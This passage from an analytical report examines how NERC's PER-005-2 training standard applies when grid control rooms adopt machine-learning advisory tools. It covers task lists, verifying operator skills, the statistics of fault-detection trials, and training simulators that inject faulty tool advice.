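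"Review and approve the recommendation" describes the new routine more accurately but is the worst of the three, because it implies that the operator will approve. Trainers could meet it by teaching operators where the recommendation appears and which button accepts it. The entry doesn't require them to teach how to work out the 200 megawatts, or what to do after rejecting a recommendation. A standard such as "accept only if all loading will return within limits" would help, but an operator who correctly rejected the 200 megawatts would have completed the task with the line still overloaded.

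Splitting the entry gives the company the clearest duties. It must base training materials on all three parts and check each operator assigned to them, within six months if it treats them as new tasks. A company with 40 operators would record 120 results, compared with 40 for the reworded entry and possibly none for the unchanged one. The extra work may be smaller than it looks, because one simulator exercise can cover all three parts. The instructor gives the operator a sound recommendation, then one based on the wrong line status, and then switches the tool off.

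A company with many tools would still need to limit the number of entries. If a tool affected 25 tasks, splitting each into three would produce 75 entries. The signs of stale data are much the same in every task, so one shared entry on detecting the tool's faults could replace 25 separate ones, leaving 51 in total.

The generic task list that NERC published with its August 2007 draft of PER-005-1, and later dropped, is a precedent for the split. Its 374 entries covered general control centre work, transmission, generation, exchanges with neighbours and emergencies. Several entries on automatic generation control together covered supervising the software, detecting a problem and doing the software's work by hand. Operators were to monitor how plants responded to its signals, use its performance to diagnose faulty telemetry, suspend it when required, and start "manual control of generation"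 after one of its components failed.

Another entry on the 2007 list was to evaluate, test or confirm the accuracy of reliability assessment tools. A company could adapt it to a machine-learning model with very little change. These entries are not binding, but they show that people who knew the job considered supervising software, and replacing it, to be operators' tasks.

### The judgement behind "review"

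An analyst watching an operator use the recommendation tool would see only that the operator opens a display, reads it, perhaps looks at another screen, and presses a button. A list of those actions would be accurate but would leave out most of the skill.

Cognitive task analysis is a family of methods for finding out what people notice, expect and decide while they work. The analyst might review a difficult event with an experienced operator and ask what first seemed wrong, what the operator expected to happen next, and what would have changed the decision. In the overload example, the operator might explain that 200 megawatts looked too small because a nearby line had gone out for maintenance that morning. The analyst could then ask how the operator would test that suspicion.

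An operator can test the tool's advice by making part of the change and watching the result. If the tool is right, shifting the first 50 megawatts should take 20 megawatts off the line. With the nearby line out, it takes off only 12.5. An operator who predicted 20 has a good reason to stop and look for the cause, while one who knows only that the flow should fall will see it fall and carry on. Trainers can teach and check this prediction only if the analysis has identified it as part of the task.

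The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) already asks for this kind of analysis. Its staff use a guide, *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model*, to review how plant designs divide work between people and machines. Under the guide, task analysis should cover monitoring important automation, identifying when it has failed or degraded, and carrying out the backup response. For each task, analysts should consider the type of decision, the evaluations a person has to make, the feedback that shows whether an action worked, the mental workload and the time pressure.

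The guide also calls for an estimate of how long each task takes. That matters for the 30-minute overload, because deciding whether to trust the tool uses up some of that time. Suppose an operator needs 20 minutes to find and carry out a remedy by hand. If it takes 12 minutes to realise that the recommendation is wrong, only 18 of the 30 are left. Each part of the split entry might look achievable on its own, but the operator would still miss the deadline. The company would have to shorten one of the steps or tell operators to give up on a doubtful recommendation within 10 minutes.

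Adding a tool can also affect work that seems unrelated to it, so the guide has reviewers look at a person's whole role after a change to a plant. An operator who used to work out remedies for overloads by hand might have learned about that morning's line outages in the process, and used that knowledge when approving maintenance later in the shift. An entry for the overload task would not record that benefit.

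The guide was written for nuclear plants, which have far fewer possible configurations than a grid. PER-005-2 doesn't require anyone to follow it, but its general concern still applies. The NRC's *Managing the Effects of Degraded Digital Instrumentation and Control Conditions* (2025) calls the detection and management of degraded digital systems a topic of continued importance as plants automate more safety functions. The NRC has also examined adaptive automation and found its own guidance good enough for reviewing how people monitor such systems and detect their failure, but found numerous gaps elsewhere. An advisory tool that did more of the work when operators were busy would be hard to describe in a fixed task entry, since the operator's share would change from hour to hour.

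### When the tool absorbs the whole task

In the overload example, the operator still has a decision to make, but other tools can leave the operator with nothing to do until the tools stop working.

One entry on the 2007 list was to determine the reserves needed for the next hour. Suppose a Balancing Authority's operators used to do this by adding 900 megawatts for the loss of the largest power plant, 250 for error in the wind forecast and 100 for error in the demand forecast, for a total of 1,250. A machine-learning tool now estimates the likely forecast errors every hour and passes the total directly to the software that schedules the plants, so nobody in the control room calculates it any more.

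The next job analysis could remove the reserve calculation from the task list without anyone making a mistake. On the sample questionnaire attached to the Department of Energy's training handbook (1994), workers circle zero, for "never", beside any task they aren't responsible for. Every operator would circle zero for the reserve calculation, and the reviewers, who have to make sure that the list contains only tasks belonging to the job, would take it off.

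HSI's *The Real Challenge with PER-005 Compliance* gives similar advice, saying that the key question for auditors is whether a training programme reflects how operators work today. HSI sells help with updating these programmes, so its page is weak evidence of what auditors do. Keeping the task list current makes sense for most changes, but a company that took this advice literally would delete the calculation the tool now does.

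Once a company takes a task off the list, it no longer has to train operators in that task or verify that they can do it, and the removal doesn't trigger a final check. Neither the current standard nor the earlier version, PER-005-1, has a step for asking whether operators might still need a task before the company removes it. In PER-005-1, NERC described the purpose of the yearly update as identifying "new or modified tasks for inclusion in training".

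Then the tool stops on a windy night, with 1,250 megawatts still on the screen. The wind forecast could now be wrong by 600 megawatts, so the operators need 900 + 600 + 100 = 1,600 megawatts, 350 more than the screen shows. Those hired since the task was deleted may never have learned the calculation, and the others may be out of practice. The shortfall will stay hidden until a plant trips or the wind drops.

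A broader entry could reduce the effect. If "maintain operating reserve" stays on the list, the company can hardly claim that operators don't need to understand how much reserve is enough, because one could argue that a systematic approach covers the knowledge behind each task. But an operator could pass a check on that entry by keeping reserves at whatever figure the tool supplied, without anyone having to check the calculation.

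### Whether emergency tasks have to stay listed

A defender of the present standard could reply that this deletion would violate it. As NERC argued when it dropped the 32-hour minimum, a company's list must include the emergency tasks "performed by System Operators". The defender would argue that a task operators must do when a tool fails is an emergency task, so the company can't remove it.

The argument works well for the overload. Relieving a limit violation is plainly a reliability-related task, and a company that deleted it from its list would have no good defence. But the argument does less to stop a company from rewriting the task as "review and approve the recommendation". That company could point out that limit violations are still on its list, even though the list no longer requires operators to be able to resolve one without the tool.

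The argument is weaker for the reserve calculation. Working out the next hour's reserves is routine, and losing the software on a calm night isn't an emergency for the grid. It may become one if the operators get the number wrong, but by then it is too late to do the calculation. The 2007 draft gives the argument some support. It listed forecasting tools, real-time contingency analysis and operating from a backup control centre as emergency training subjects, so its drafters took a broad view of what prepares someone for an emergency. PER-005-2 has no such list.

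The task-list requirement in PER-005-1 included the phrase "performed by System Operators." Read strictly, that phrase would let a company drop any task that software now does, including the calculation that operators no longer perform. The corresponding part of PER-005-2 omits the phrase, although NERC told FERC that its rewording of R1 made no substantive change.

That reading, however, would also leave restoration after a total blackout off the task list, because most operators will never do it, and nobody would accept that omission. "Performed" has to include work that the company expects its operators to do if the need arises, even if they haven't done it lately.

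On this reading, the best guide to whether a task stays on the list is the company's procedure for losing the tool. If the procedure requires operators to calculate reserves by hand, the company has given them that task, and it belongs on the list however rarely they do it. An auditor could compare the procedure with the task list in a few minutes. If the procedure switches to a second copy of the software, the company has a reasonable case for removing the task, at least while the copies are unlikely to fail together. Two copies of the same model would protect against a broken server, but both would make the same mistake on a day unlike their training data. A company with no procedure for losing the tool has probably left the work to whoever is on shift, without listing it or training anyone to do it.

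## Checking that operators can do the job after a tool changes

Under R3, one successful check of an operator's ability to do a listed task can be enough for a whole career unless the task changes. A change to an advisory tool can make that check nearly useless as evidence that the operator can still do the task, without clearly requiring a new one.

### What counts as proof

NERC accepts a dated record of an operator's capability, a supervisor's check sheet or the result of a learning assessment as evidence that the operator can do the job. These can prove different things, and some may not show whether the operator would notice an overload tool recommending its usual 200-megawatt shift when a line outage means 320 megawatts are needed.

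Of three ways to check an operator's skills after a tool changes, a simulator exercise gives the best evidence, provided that the simulator includes the tool. The instructor can introduce a fault without warning, such as a wrong line status in the tool, then record whether the operator notices it and how long the remedy takes. A written test can ask every operator what to do about the same fault, but because the question describes the fault, a correct answer doesn't show that the operator would notice it. A supervisor who signs a check sheet after watching an operator clear an overload has seen real work, but probably when the tool was right.

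*Application Guidance PER-005 System Personnel Training* (2011), a set of Midwest Reliability Organization slides by a team of industry experts, illustrates the gap between knowing a procedure and carrying it out. In an online course on evacuating the control room, operators list what to take with them and describe where to report. In the matching drill, they have one minute to call the security centre, one to contact the backup site, one to transfer the phones and two to gather their things. An operator could get full marks on the course and still be too slow in the drill.

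The experts wrote these non-binding slides for PER-005-1, but their advice on verification still fits. They advise a company to decide in advance how to verify a task, who may do it and what happens when someone fails. R3 leaves all of this to the company. It doesn't even require the company to remove an operator from a task after a failed verification, although a company that kept the operator on the task would still lack the verification that R3 requires.

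Records of ordinary work may not count as evidence of training or verification. *NERC Case Notes*, a summary of enforcement cases by the law firm White & Case, describes a case against Rochester Public Utilities, which had 12 tasks on its list under PER-005-1. The utility had training records for four of them, all from its Reliability Coordinator's annual restoration drill. For the other eight, it offered daily operator logs, which confirmed that operators had performed the tasks. The Midwest Reliability Organization, the Regional Entity in the case, found that the logs proved neither training nor verification. The utility paid a total of $10,000 for the two violations.

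The logs did help the utility, because the Regional Entity accepted them as some evidence of competence and took this into account when it judged the risk to the grid to be moderate. Its distinction makes sense for advisory tools too. A log can show that an operator accepted 500 recommendations in a year, but not whether the operator should have rejected 20 of them, unless somebody checked those decisions.

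### When a change requires a new check

Part 3.1 of NERC's *Reliability Standard PER-005-2* requires a new check within six months of "a modification or addition" of a task. But in the standard's severity table, the six months run from a modification to the company's task list. NERC's 2014 petition is closer to the table because it describes part 3.1 as covering a new or modified task added to the list.

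The two versions can give very different deadlines. Suppose a company reviews its list in January 2026, installs a forecasting tool in February and doesn't review the list again until December 2027. If the installation modified the task, the checks were due by August 2026. If the six months start only when the company edits its list, and it does so at the December review, the checks aren't due until June 2028, 28 months after operators began using the tool. Under this second version, a company that never edits the entry would never have to do the checks.

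NERC's *Consideration of Comments Summary* (2013), which gives the drafters' explanation, favours the earlier deadline. It told companies to verify operators within six months of the change and not to wait for the annual review. The binding text of part 3.1 also refers to the task, and a severity table only grades breaches of a Requirement, so it would be odd to let the table narrow the duty. A company that relied on the table would have an argument, but it would be taking a risk.

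That still leaves the question of when a new tool modifies a task. NERC's draft audit worksheet gives a partial answer. Rewording an entry for clarity, in a way that doesn't affect "the task performance or knowledge requirements", isn't a modification. NERC didn't state the reverse, that any change affecting performance or knowledge is one, but an auditor could reasonably draw that conclusion. Applied to advisory tools, it would give results like these:

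| Change | What is different for the operator | Does part 3.1 apply? |
|---|---|---|
| A model's forecast replaces the operator's own estimate | Has to judge a forecast instead of making one | Probably |
| A new screen shows the same information in a different layout | Has to find it | Probably not, unless the steps change |
| Retraining removes a steady 300-megawatt error | Has to stop correcting for it | Arguably |
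| Retraining makes the forecast slightly more accurate on average | Nothing noticeable | No |
| Retraining makes the forecast worse on icy days | Has to distrust it in new conditions | Arguably, if anyone finds out |

The two arguable cases matter most for safety. They are also the easiest to overlook, because only the knowledge the task requires has changed, and the entry on the task list is still correct.

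In 2011, the Midwest Reliability Organization's experts proposed a filter, a routine for catching changes to a task as they occur. Their examples of what a company should document include changes to tools, steps and references, so they already thought a new tool could change a task. They left each company to decide when a task had changed enough to need another check.

For a machine-learning tool, the filter could be a short form that developers complete with every release. They would answer whether operators have to do anything differently, and whether anything the trainers taught operators about the tool's errors is no longer true. A yes to either question would start the six-month period. The form wouldn't catch a new weakness the developers had missed, but it would give an auditor a dated record of why the company did or didn't repeat its checks.

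Auditors can check a company's claim that nothing has changed. Under the draft worksheet, they ask whether the company has added or modified any tasks, compare its current task list with an earlier one, and draw on what they know of its operations. The comparison won't reveal a new tool if the task's entry stayed the same, so an auditor would have to learn about the tool some other way, such as from the operators.

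### Six months and the pace of updates

Part 3.1 doesn't stop operators from using a changed tool before they've been checked on the new task. A tool that updates every hour would produce about 4,400 forecasts in six months, and an operator could act on any of them before that check. A company can set its own rule that nobody uses a tool unsupervised until they've passed, which would be sensible for a tool that recommends switching or load cuts.

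The six-month window suits a new procedure that will stay in place for years, but it fits poorly with models that are tuned continuously, as ERCOT expects its own to be. If a company retrains a model every January, April, July and October, checks on the January version are due by July, when the company will already be installing that version's second replacement. The company could finish every check on time and still have operators working with a version on which nobody had tested them.

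Checking every operator on every version would waste time on changes too small to matter. The company would do better to verify skills that operators will still need after the model is retrained, such as comparing the forecast with recent output, noticing when inputs have stopped updating, and working without the tool. It could then limit extra checks to releases that change how the tool fails.

### How NERC grades missing checks

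The severity of an R3 violation depends on the share of operators whom the company has verified on all of their assigned tasks. A share of at least 90% but less than 100% is a moderate violation, at least 70% but less than 90% is high, and anything lower is severe. A company with 40 operators would have a moderate violation if it had fully verified 36 of them (90%), a high one if it had verified 30 (75%), and a severe one if it had verified 27 (67.5%).

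The severity bands count people, not checks, so a company that misses fewer checks can receive the more severe violation. Suppose two companies each have 40 operators with 75 tasks apiece, or 3,000 checks per company. At the first, 13 operators each lack one check. The company has completed 2,987 checks, but only 27 operators are fully verified, so the violation is severe. At the second, one recruit has had no checks and everyone else is complete. That leaves 75 checks missing, but the violation is only moderate, even though letting an untested person run the grid is surely more dangerous.

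A new tool could easily leave operators unverified on some of their tasks. If a company adds detecting the tool's faults to its task list and 13 operators never take the check, those 13 are no longer verified on all their tasks. Missing the six-month deadline for a new or modified task is also a high-severity violation, whether one operator is late or 40 are.

### The Bonneville case

On a literal reading, a company can't breach R3 over a task that isn't on its list. Enforcement staff may not accept that reading, as a case against the Bonneville Power Administration shows. Bonneville is a federal agency that runs about 15,000 circuit miles of transmission in the Pacific Northwest.

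WECC, the Regional Entity for the western grid, audited Bonneville in October 2013 under PER-005-1. According to White & Case, WECC compared Bonneville's task list with a definition of "reliability-related task" provided during the audit, interviewed operators about their work, and concluded that the list omitted key tasks. It also found a breach of R2, the predecessor of today's R3, because Bonneville couldn't have verified that its operators could perform tasks it had never identified. WECC dated the violations from 1 April 2013 to 7 June 2017.

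The case is strong evidence that a short task list isn't safe, because WECC found Bonneville's list deficient without an official list of tasks to compare it with. An auditor could do the same with an advisory tool by asking operators what they do when the forecast looks wrong, then checking whether that work is on the list.

The case also shows how much training records can differ from actual training. WECC confirmed that Bonneville had a history of competent training that went beyond its task list. WECC therefore lowered its estimate of the likelihood of harm, but the violation stood. A US appeals court had ruled in 2014 that federal agencies can't be fined for violating reliability standards, so the lack of a penalty is little evidence of how seriously NERC took the breach.

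White & Case also list a case against DTE Electric under PER-005-1, but it concerns untested relays at power plants and has no bearing on operator training. It appears to be a misfiled case about PRC-005, a standard on maintaining protection equipment. The Bonneville and Rochester cases concern the older standard, and neither involves machine learning. But in them a Regional Entity rejected a task list as incomplete and rejected logs as proof of ability, and R3 carries over the same basic duty.

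### How much one pass proves

Even a well-designed check with a planted fault tells a company little if the operator takes it only once. If an operator misses a share m of the tool's errors, the chance of catching all of n errors in a row is

(1 − m)ⁿ

An operator who misses half of the problems presented in trials has a 50% chance of passing a single trial, and one who misses 10% has a 90% chance. At 95% confidence, one pass rules out only miss rates above 95%.

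To show with 95% confidence that an operator misses fewer than 10% of tool errors, the company needs the operator to catch the error in 29 out of 29 trials. Someone who misses 10% of errors would have less than a 5% chance of doing that (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047), whereas 28 trials would fall just short (0.9²⁸ ≈ 0.052). R3 requires one sign-off, which might not include any tool errors.

The test has to include correct recommendations as well as the 29 faulty ones, because otherwise an operator could pass by rejecting them all. With three correct recommendations for each faulty one, the test has 116 cases. At three minutes each, it would take 5.8 hours per operator, or 232 hours for a staff of 40, not counting the instructor's time.

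Requiring an operator to catch all 29 errors would also fail many good operators. Someone who misses only 2% of errors has a 44% chance of missing at least one in 29 trials. The company could allow one miss, but it would then need 46 error trials to support the same claim. Either way, the result applies only to the kinds of error in the test, so catching 29 frozen weather feeds shows very little about whether the operator would notice a wrong line status.

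### Cheaper tests

Pooled results from a crew can't replace individual checks, because R3 requires the company to verify each person. If ten operators face three error trials each and nobody misses any, the 30 clean trials show with 95% confidence that the crew's average miss rate is below 10%. That would be good evidence that the training works, but one operator could still be performing poorly. If one of the ten misses half of all errors and the others never miss, the average miss rate is only 5%, and the crew has a one-in-eight chance of a perfect result.

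Testing operators on harder cases would also save time. Suppose an operator who misses 10% of ordinary errors would miss 30% of subtle ones. That operator would have only about a 4% chance (0.7⁹) of catching nine subtle errors in a row, so nine subtle trials without a miss would be about as strong evidence of skill as 29 ordinary ones. The company would need data from earlier tests to support the 30% figure. If the subtle errors turned out to be easy to spot, nine trials would be much weaker evidence than the company believed.

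Another option is to run three error trials a month during training that operators already attend. This would reach 30 trials in ten months and also show whether an operator was getting worse. However, if the company retrained the model every quarter, each version would get only about nine trials. Nine ordinary trials without a miss show only that the miss rate is below about 28%.

Short tests are far better at finding weak operators than at certifying good ones. With five error trials, an operator who misses half of the tool's errors has a 97% chance of missing at least one, but an operator who misses 10% will catch all five more than half the time. A sensible design would therefore give every operator five varied error trials and respond to a miss with more practice and more trials rather than an automatic failure. With 15 correct recommendations mixed in, the test would take an hour.

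### Whether to repeat the check

R3's drafters described it as a chance to create a baseline for assessing training needs, and the grid operators that jointly supported PER-005-2 told FERC that R3 required companies to verify operators' "initial capabilities". It was not designed as a recurring test. A company has to keep refreshing its operators' knowledge, but it doesn't have to check again whether they can do a task that hasn't changed.

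The best reason to repeat the check is that an advisory tool can change what an operator practises without changing the listed task. An operator who passed an overload check in 2016 may have worked out dozens of remedies by hand in the years before. If a tool now recommends the remedies, that operator has less recent practice than when the check was signed. Refresher classes may help, but an attendance record doesn't show whether they helped enough.

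The objection to rechecks is mainly about time. In comments collected by NERC (2013), a respondent who thought the standard's two-year lead time was too short pointed out that training staff typically have several duties. They also have to train replacements for operators who retire or leave, on top of the continual training that existing operators already receive. A company might take the time for rechecks from the teaching that would have improved the results.

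Repeating every check every year would be a poor use of that time. With 40 operators and 75 tasks, there would be 3,000 checks, which would take 1,000 hours at 20 minutes each. Most would cover tasks that operators do every week in front of colleagues. Annual checks would also add to the individual records that PJM complained about.

Giving each operator an hour of tool-error trials a year would take 40 hours of operators' time, plus the instructors' time and the cost of covering shifts. That is a modest commitment for a company whose operators rely on a tool every day, and much less than the 232 hours of the full test. The company could add a check whenever a release changed how the tool fails, without adding checks for routine tasks. None of this would require a new standard.

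A mandatory yearly recheck is harder to justify because, like the old 32-hour minimum, it would apply to small companies with no machine-learning tools as well as to large ones that depend on them. A narrower rule could require a recheck only for tasks where a tool normally supplies the answer and the operator would have to supply it if the tool failed. NERC would first have to decide when changing a tool counts as modifying a task, or companies would disagree about this rule as they can about part 3.1.

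## Training simulators and what emergency simulation teaches

Testing operators on tool errors requires a simulator that can run the advisory tool and make it give bad advice. Training simulators reproduce the grid and the control room, but R4 of PER-005-2 requires them to reproduce only the grid. So whether emergency practice prepares operators for a faulty advisory tool depends on what each company adds to its simulator.

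Control Data, a computer company, unveiled the first grid training simulator in 1977, according to Bose and colleagues. Until then, new operators learned from experienced ones and could take years to see enough emergencies to become confident. Early simulators could model networks of fewer than 100 nodes, which was enough to practise general procedures. By 2000 they could model thousands of nodes, so instructors could recreate a real emergency in a model of a company's own grid.

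### Inside a training simulator

A simulator has three parts: a model of the grid, a model of the control centre and a station for the instructor.

The grid model usually advances one second at a time. It takes demand from a daily curve, works out how the generators respond, and recalculates the voltage at every node and the flow on every line. If protection equipment would disconnect a line, the simulator opens the line's breakers and starts the next calculation from the altered network. Trainees see the results as readings on their screens, and their commands go back into the model.

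If generation falls short of demand by ΔP, frequency initially changes at a rate of

df/dt = −f₀ΔP / (2HS)

where f₀ is 60 hertz, S is the total rated output of the running generators, and H is the number of seconds for which the energy in their spinning parts could supply that output. Suppose a plant producing 500 megawatts trips, leaving generators rated at 10,000 megawatts with an H of 5. Frequency starts falling by 60 × 500 / (2 × 5 × 10,000) = 0.3 hertz a second. The modelled generators then increase their output, which slows the fall.

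This common type of simulator assumes that all the generators in a connected area share one frequency, and it leaves out changes that happen in less than a second. Real control room readings refresh only every few seconds, so operators wouldn't see the difference. Some newer simulators use steps of about ten milliseconds, so they can reproduce readings from phasor measurement units, fast sensors that some automatic protection relies on. These simulators need a lot of data that the EMS doesn't normally hold.

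The control centre part of the simulator provides the displays, alarms and controls. It also needs its own phone system, because a trainee using the company's ordinary phones could accidentally give an order to someone running the real grid.

The instructor uses the third station to set the starting conditions, trigger failures, and play the plant operators and neighbouring companies that trainees call. The instructor can also pause and rewind the exercise, and replay it afterwards. Bose and colleagues suggest building hard scenarios by using contingency analysis to find a series of failures that would cascade unless the operators acted within 30 minutes or less. Many company simulators can also load a real event captured from the control room.

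### Replicas, generic simulators and tabletop drills

A replica copies one company's control room. Companies often buy it from the vendor that supplies their EMS, so it can use the same grid model and screens. Many companies train in their backup control centre, which usually duplicates the main one. A replica may still differ from the real room in small ways. Australia's market operator trains staff in a reproduction of its control room, but *Investigating Cognitive Load in Energy Network Control Rooms* notes that the reproduction uses one large display in place of two.

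Generic simulators use a standard or invented grid and general-purpose screens. They suit new operators, who can learn how power systems behave without first learning one company's procedures. Trainers can also reuse the same lessons for years. PJM has taught large classes this way since 2003. In one classroom, it ran 30 simulations for 120 people.

Regional drills combine a model of the real grid with a common set of screens that imitates the systems of many companies. More than 250 people from utilities in the southwestern US trained on one such model over five weeks. Operators have about an hour on the first day to learn the screens, so these drills are better for practising coordination than for learning a particular company's software.

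Universities build scenarios on invented grids because real grid data is confidential. In *Design Considerations for Operational Power System Simulation Scenarios*, Wallison, Gaskamp and colleagues (2020) describe a scenario in which teams of three operate a simulated southern Texas grid on a hot day, with the hours from 10 a.m. to 8 p.m. compressed into ten minutes. At that speed, trainees can see how demand, cost and voltage move together, but a 15-minute emergency deadline would pass in 15 seconds.

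Another of their scenarios simulates a geomagnetic storm, a solar disturbance that drives unwanted currents through transformers. The scenario lasts about 16 minutes and uses a grid of only 39 nodes so that the user can see everything on one screen. The designers raised the storm's peak electric field from 8 to 13 volts per kilometre to make the exercise harder. Very few operators have worked through even a moderate geomagnetic storm, so most can practise only on a simulator.

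In a tabletop drill, an operator might say "I'd start the plant at the river", and the instructor decides what happens next. Tabletop drills are good for rehearsing who calls whom, and they can include police, fire crews and other utilities. But an operator would learn that the plant raised the voltage by less than expected only if the instructor thought to mention it.

Cassiadoro and colleagues found that companies prefer simulators but often struggle to maintain their own, because someone has to keep the grid model working and write the scenarios.

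### What R4 accepts

R4 doesn't define its phrase "replicates the operational behavior of the BES", so the table below is an interpretation.

| Method | What reacts to the operator's actions | Does it meet R4? |
|---|---|---|
| Replica simulator | A model of the company's own grid | Yes |
| Regional simulator | A model of the real regional grid | Yes |
| Generic simulator | A model of a standard or invented grid | Probably |
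| Playback of a recorded event | Nothing | Doubtful |
| Tabletop drill | The instructor | Probably not by itself |

The case for generic simulators is that NERC requires a "company-specific" task list in R1 but didn't use that term for the simulation in R4. An invented grid that obeys the same physics can behave like a real high-voltage grid without matching any company's layout. An auditor might still ask whether a very small or simple model behaves enough like a real grid.

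An operator can earn simulation hours towards a NERC certificate in a tabletop drill that does not meet the employer's training requirement under R4.

Because the BES is the grid itself, R4 appears to let a company leave advisory tools out of its simulator, but not automatic generation control. Automatic generation control changes generators' output directly, so a simulator without it would respond differently from the real grid when a plant tripped. An advisory tool affects the grid only through an operator, and the simulated grid responds to a given command the same way whether or not a tool suggested it. The distinction is weaker for a tool that sends its results directly to the software that schedules plants.

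Bose and colleagues go further than R4, writing that the control centre part of a training simulator must emulate all the software tools available to the operator. A company that follows R4 alone could hold its emergency drills without the advisory tool and cover the tool's faults on a few slides. Its operators would then never practise deciding whether to trust the tool's advice while alarms were coming in and a deadline was approaching.

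### A voltage emergency, minute by minute

*A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues, 2022) works through an emergency on a 118-node test grid. Contingency analysis shows that losing one transmission line would drop the voltage at a substation to 80% of normal. Nothing has failed yet, but the operations manual gives the operator 15 minutes to deal with any predicted voltage below 90%, and allows the operator to disconnect customers if the voltage might collapse.

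The operator looks for the cause and finds a large load with no capacitors close enough to raise the voltage. The nearest power plant is off but available, so the operator asks it to start. That isn't enough, and no other plant is close, so the operator has to disconnect some customers.

The middle column of the table below follows that sequence, with invented timings and megawatts. The right-hand column adds an invented advisory tool. In both versions, the instructor has taken a line near a second, more distant plant out of service for maintenance, but the tool's data still shows it as in service. The voltages are what contingency analysis predicts if the threatened line fails.

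| Minute | Without the tool | With a wrong recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Contingency analysis predicts 80% | Same warning. The tool recommends starting the distant plant and forecasts 94% |
| 2 | The operator traces the problem to the large load | The operator accepts the advice and calls the distant plant |
| 4 | The operator asks the nearest plant to start | The operator waits |
| 7 | The operator waits | The distant plant is running, but the prediction is 81% |
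| 9 | The nearest plant is running, and the prediction is 88% | The operator looks for the reason |
| 10 | The operator orders 50 megawatts of customers disconnected | The operator finds the line outage. The nearest plant needs five minutes to start, too long to be useful |
| 11 | Field staff and substations carry out the order | The operator orders 130 megawatts disconnected |
| 12 | The prediction is 93%, with no new problems | Field staff and substations carry out the order |
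| 13 | Finished | The prediction is 93%, with no new problems |

Both operators meet the deadline, only a minute apart. But the one who followed the tool disconnects 80 megawatts more customer load, because waiting for the wrong plant left too little time to use the right one. A pass mark based only on time would not reflect the extra load disconnected.

An operator who checked the maintenance list at minute 2 would reject the advice and finish about as well as the operator without the tool. One who saw the distant plant start and assumed the problem was solved would still have a predicted 81% at minute 15. The instructor could then trip the threatened line and let the simulated voltage collapse, which can't be done safely on a real grid.

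Wenskovitch and colleagues scored performance on completion time, how much the operator changed the grid, and how far equipment remained outside its limits. For a drill with a faulty tool, the instructor would also need to record when the operator first doubted the advice and why. A log of which screens the operator opened would help.

The debriefing after an exercise matters as much as the scores. *Simulation as a Training Method for Electricity Workers' Safety*, which covers workers on local distribution networks, argues that how well simulation works depends strongly on debriefing. In the voltage exercise, the instructor could replay minute 7 and ask what the operator expected the distant plant to do. An operator who had no expectation needs different help from one who noticed the gap between 94% and 81% but explained it away.

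### Putting the tool into the simulator

To run the second version of the exercise, the company needs a copy of the advisory model it uses in the control room. The copy must include the model's settings, such as the score at which it gives a warning, and the software that prepares its inputs. Whenever developers retrain the live model, someone has to update the copy, or operators will practise with an outdated version.

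A learned tool may also be useless on a generic simulator. Wenskovitch and colleagues tested ACAT, a neural-network tool that recommends ways to fix problems found by contingency analysis. Its developers had trained it on one grid with a fixed layout, so its advice would be meaningless on a simulator's invented grid with different substations. A company that trains operators on a generic simulator would need a separate model for that grid, and that model might not make the same mistakes as the one in the control room.

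The hardest part is giving the tool realistic inputs. A simulator can produce readings that agree perfectly, while real ones are noisy and sometimes late. It may have no weather data, or weather data that doesn't match the simulated demand. A wind forecast model given inconsistent data may always be wrong in the simulator, and a recommendation tool given clean data may never be wrong. Either would give operators a false impression of the tool. A tool that reads phasor measurement units also couldn't run properly on a simulator that advances one second at a time.

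A company can test whether the simulator's copy of a tool matches the live one by feeding a week of recorded control-room data through the simulator's data links and comparing the copy's output with the live tool's. If the live forecast was off by 3% on average and the copy's is off by 9%, something is wrong with the copy's inputs or version.

The instructor then needs a way to cause errors on purpose. One way is to corrupt an input, such as the status of the line in the voltage exercise, and let the model produce bad advice from it. The error will look realistic, and any explanation on the screen will fit it. However, the model may still give good advice despite the bad input, leaving the exercise without an error. The other way is to replace the output with text the instructor has written. This works every time and gives every trainee the same test, but the real tool might never give advice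 like it.

Language models complicate simulator training because they can give different answers to the same question. The instructor can record one bad answer and show it to everyone, but operators then can't ask follow-up questions, which is one way they might expose the error.

In 2006, researchers at PNNL were surprised to learn from vendors that hands-on simulators for grid operators didn't normally include misleading readings. *New system trains good grid operators with bad data* (2006) reports that the vendor AREVA T&D worked with the researchers on scenarios containing false data. Dagle (2006), in *"Partial Panel" Operator Training*, confirms that PNNL had to change the simulator software. "Partial panel" is a pilot's term for flying when some instruments have failed.

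Greitzer and Podmore (2008), in *Naturalistic Decision Making in Power Grid Operations*, describe an exercise built around such a fault. Operators restoring the grid after a blackout need to raise the voltage in one area, so they ask a plant in a neighbouring area to help. The voltage rises near the plant but not where they need it, and the flow on the connecting line doesn't change, even though the screens show the breakers closed at both ends. Someone goes to look and finds a breaker open. A faulty switch has been reporting the wrong position.

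The operators could find the fault because the grid didn't respond as a connected grid should. An instructor could adapt the exercise by giving the same false breaker position to an advisory tool. The tool would keep recommending more output from the plant, and the operators would have to recognize from the unchanged flow that the advice couldn't work.

In that exercise, the operators also have to connect two areas whose voltages are too far apart. To solve this, they need to know that a lightly loaded line raises the voltage at the end that feeds it, so feeding the line from the other area would bring the voltages closer. Nobody mentions this until step 82, and the areas are connected at step 118. An advisory tool that suggested the switching at step 20 would save a lot of time on the real grid. In training, it could take away the operators' chance to recall the principle themselves, so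 an instructor may have good reason to switch the tool off in some sessions.

### Digital twins and AI-built scenarios

A digital twin differs from an ordinary training simulator mainly in that it keeps its model up to date with live grid data, while a simulator usually starts from a saved case. Instructors could use a twin to begin an exercise with that morning's actual outages and power flows. Recent work is moving toward this use, although much of it concerns decision support or equipment specialists.

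*Special Report for SC C2 Power System Operation and Control* (Oliveira, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) summarises papers for a CIGRE meeting in August 2026. One describes LI-SA, a German project that built a detailed digital twin of a grid dominated by the power electronics that connect wind, solar and batteries. The twin supports operators' decisions about stability. Another paper describes joining a conventional operator training simulator to one that reproduces fast changes, so trainees see both in the same exercise. A third, on how Britain's grid operators managed Storm Éowyn, stresses the value of preparing on a simulator. The summaries don't report how much any of this improved operators' performance.

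*Enhancing knowledge management and skills retention in OT protection and control environments* (2026) urges companies to let engineers practise on digital twins of substations. These twins would reproduce digital protection equipment and its communications, so they would be more useful to engineers than to someone practising how to respond to the voltage emergency.

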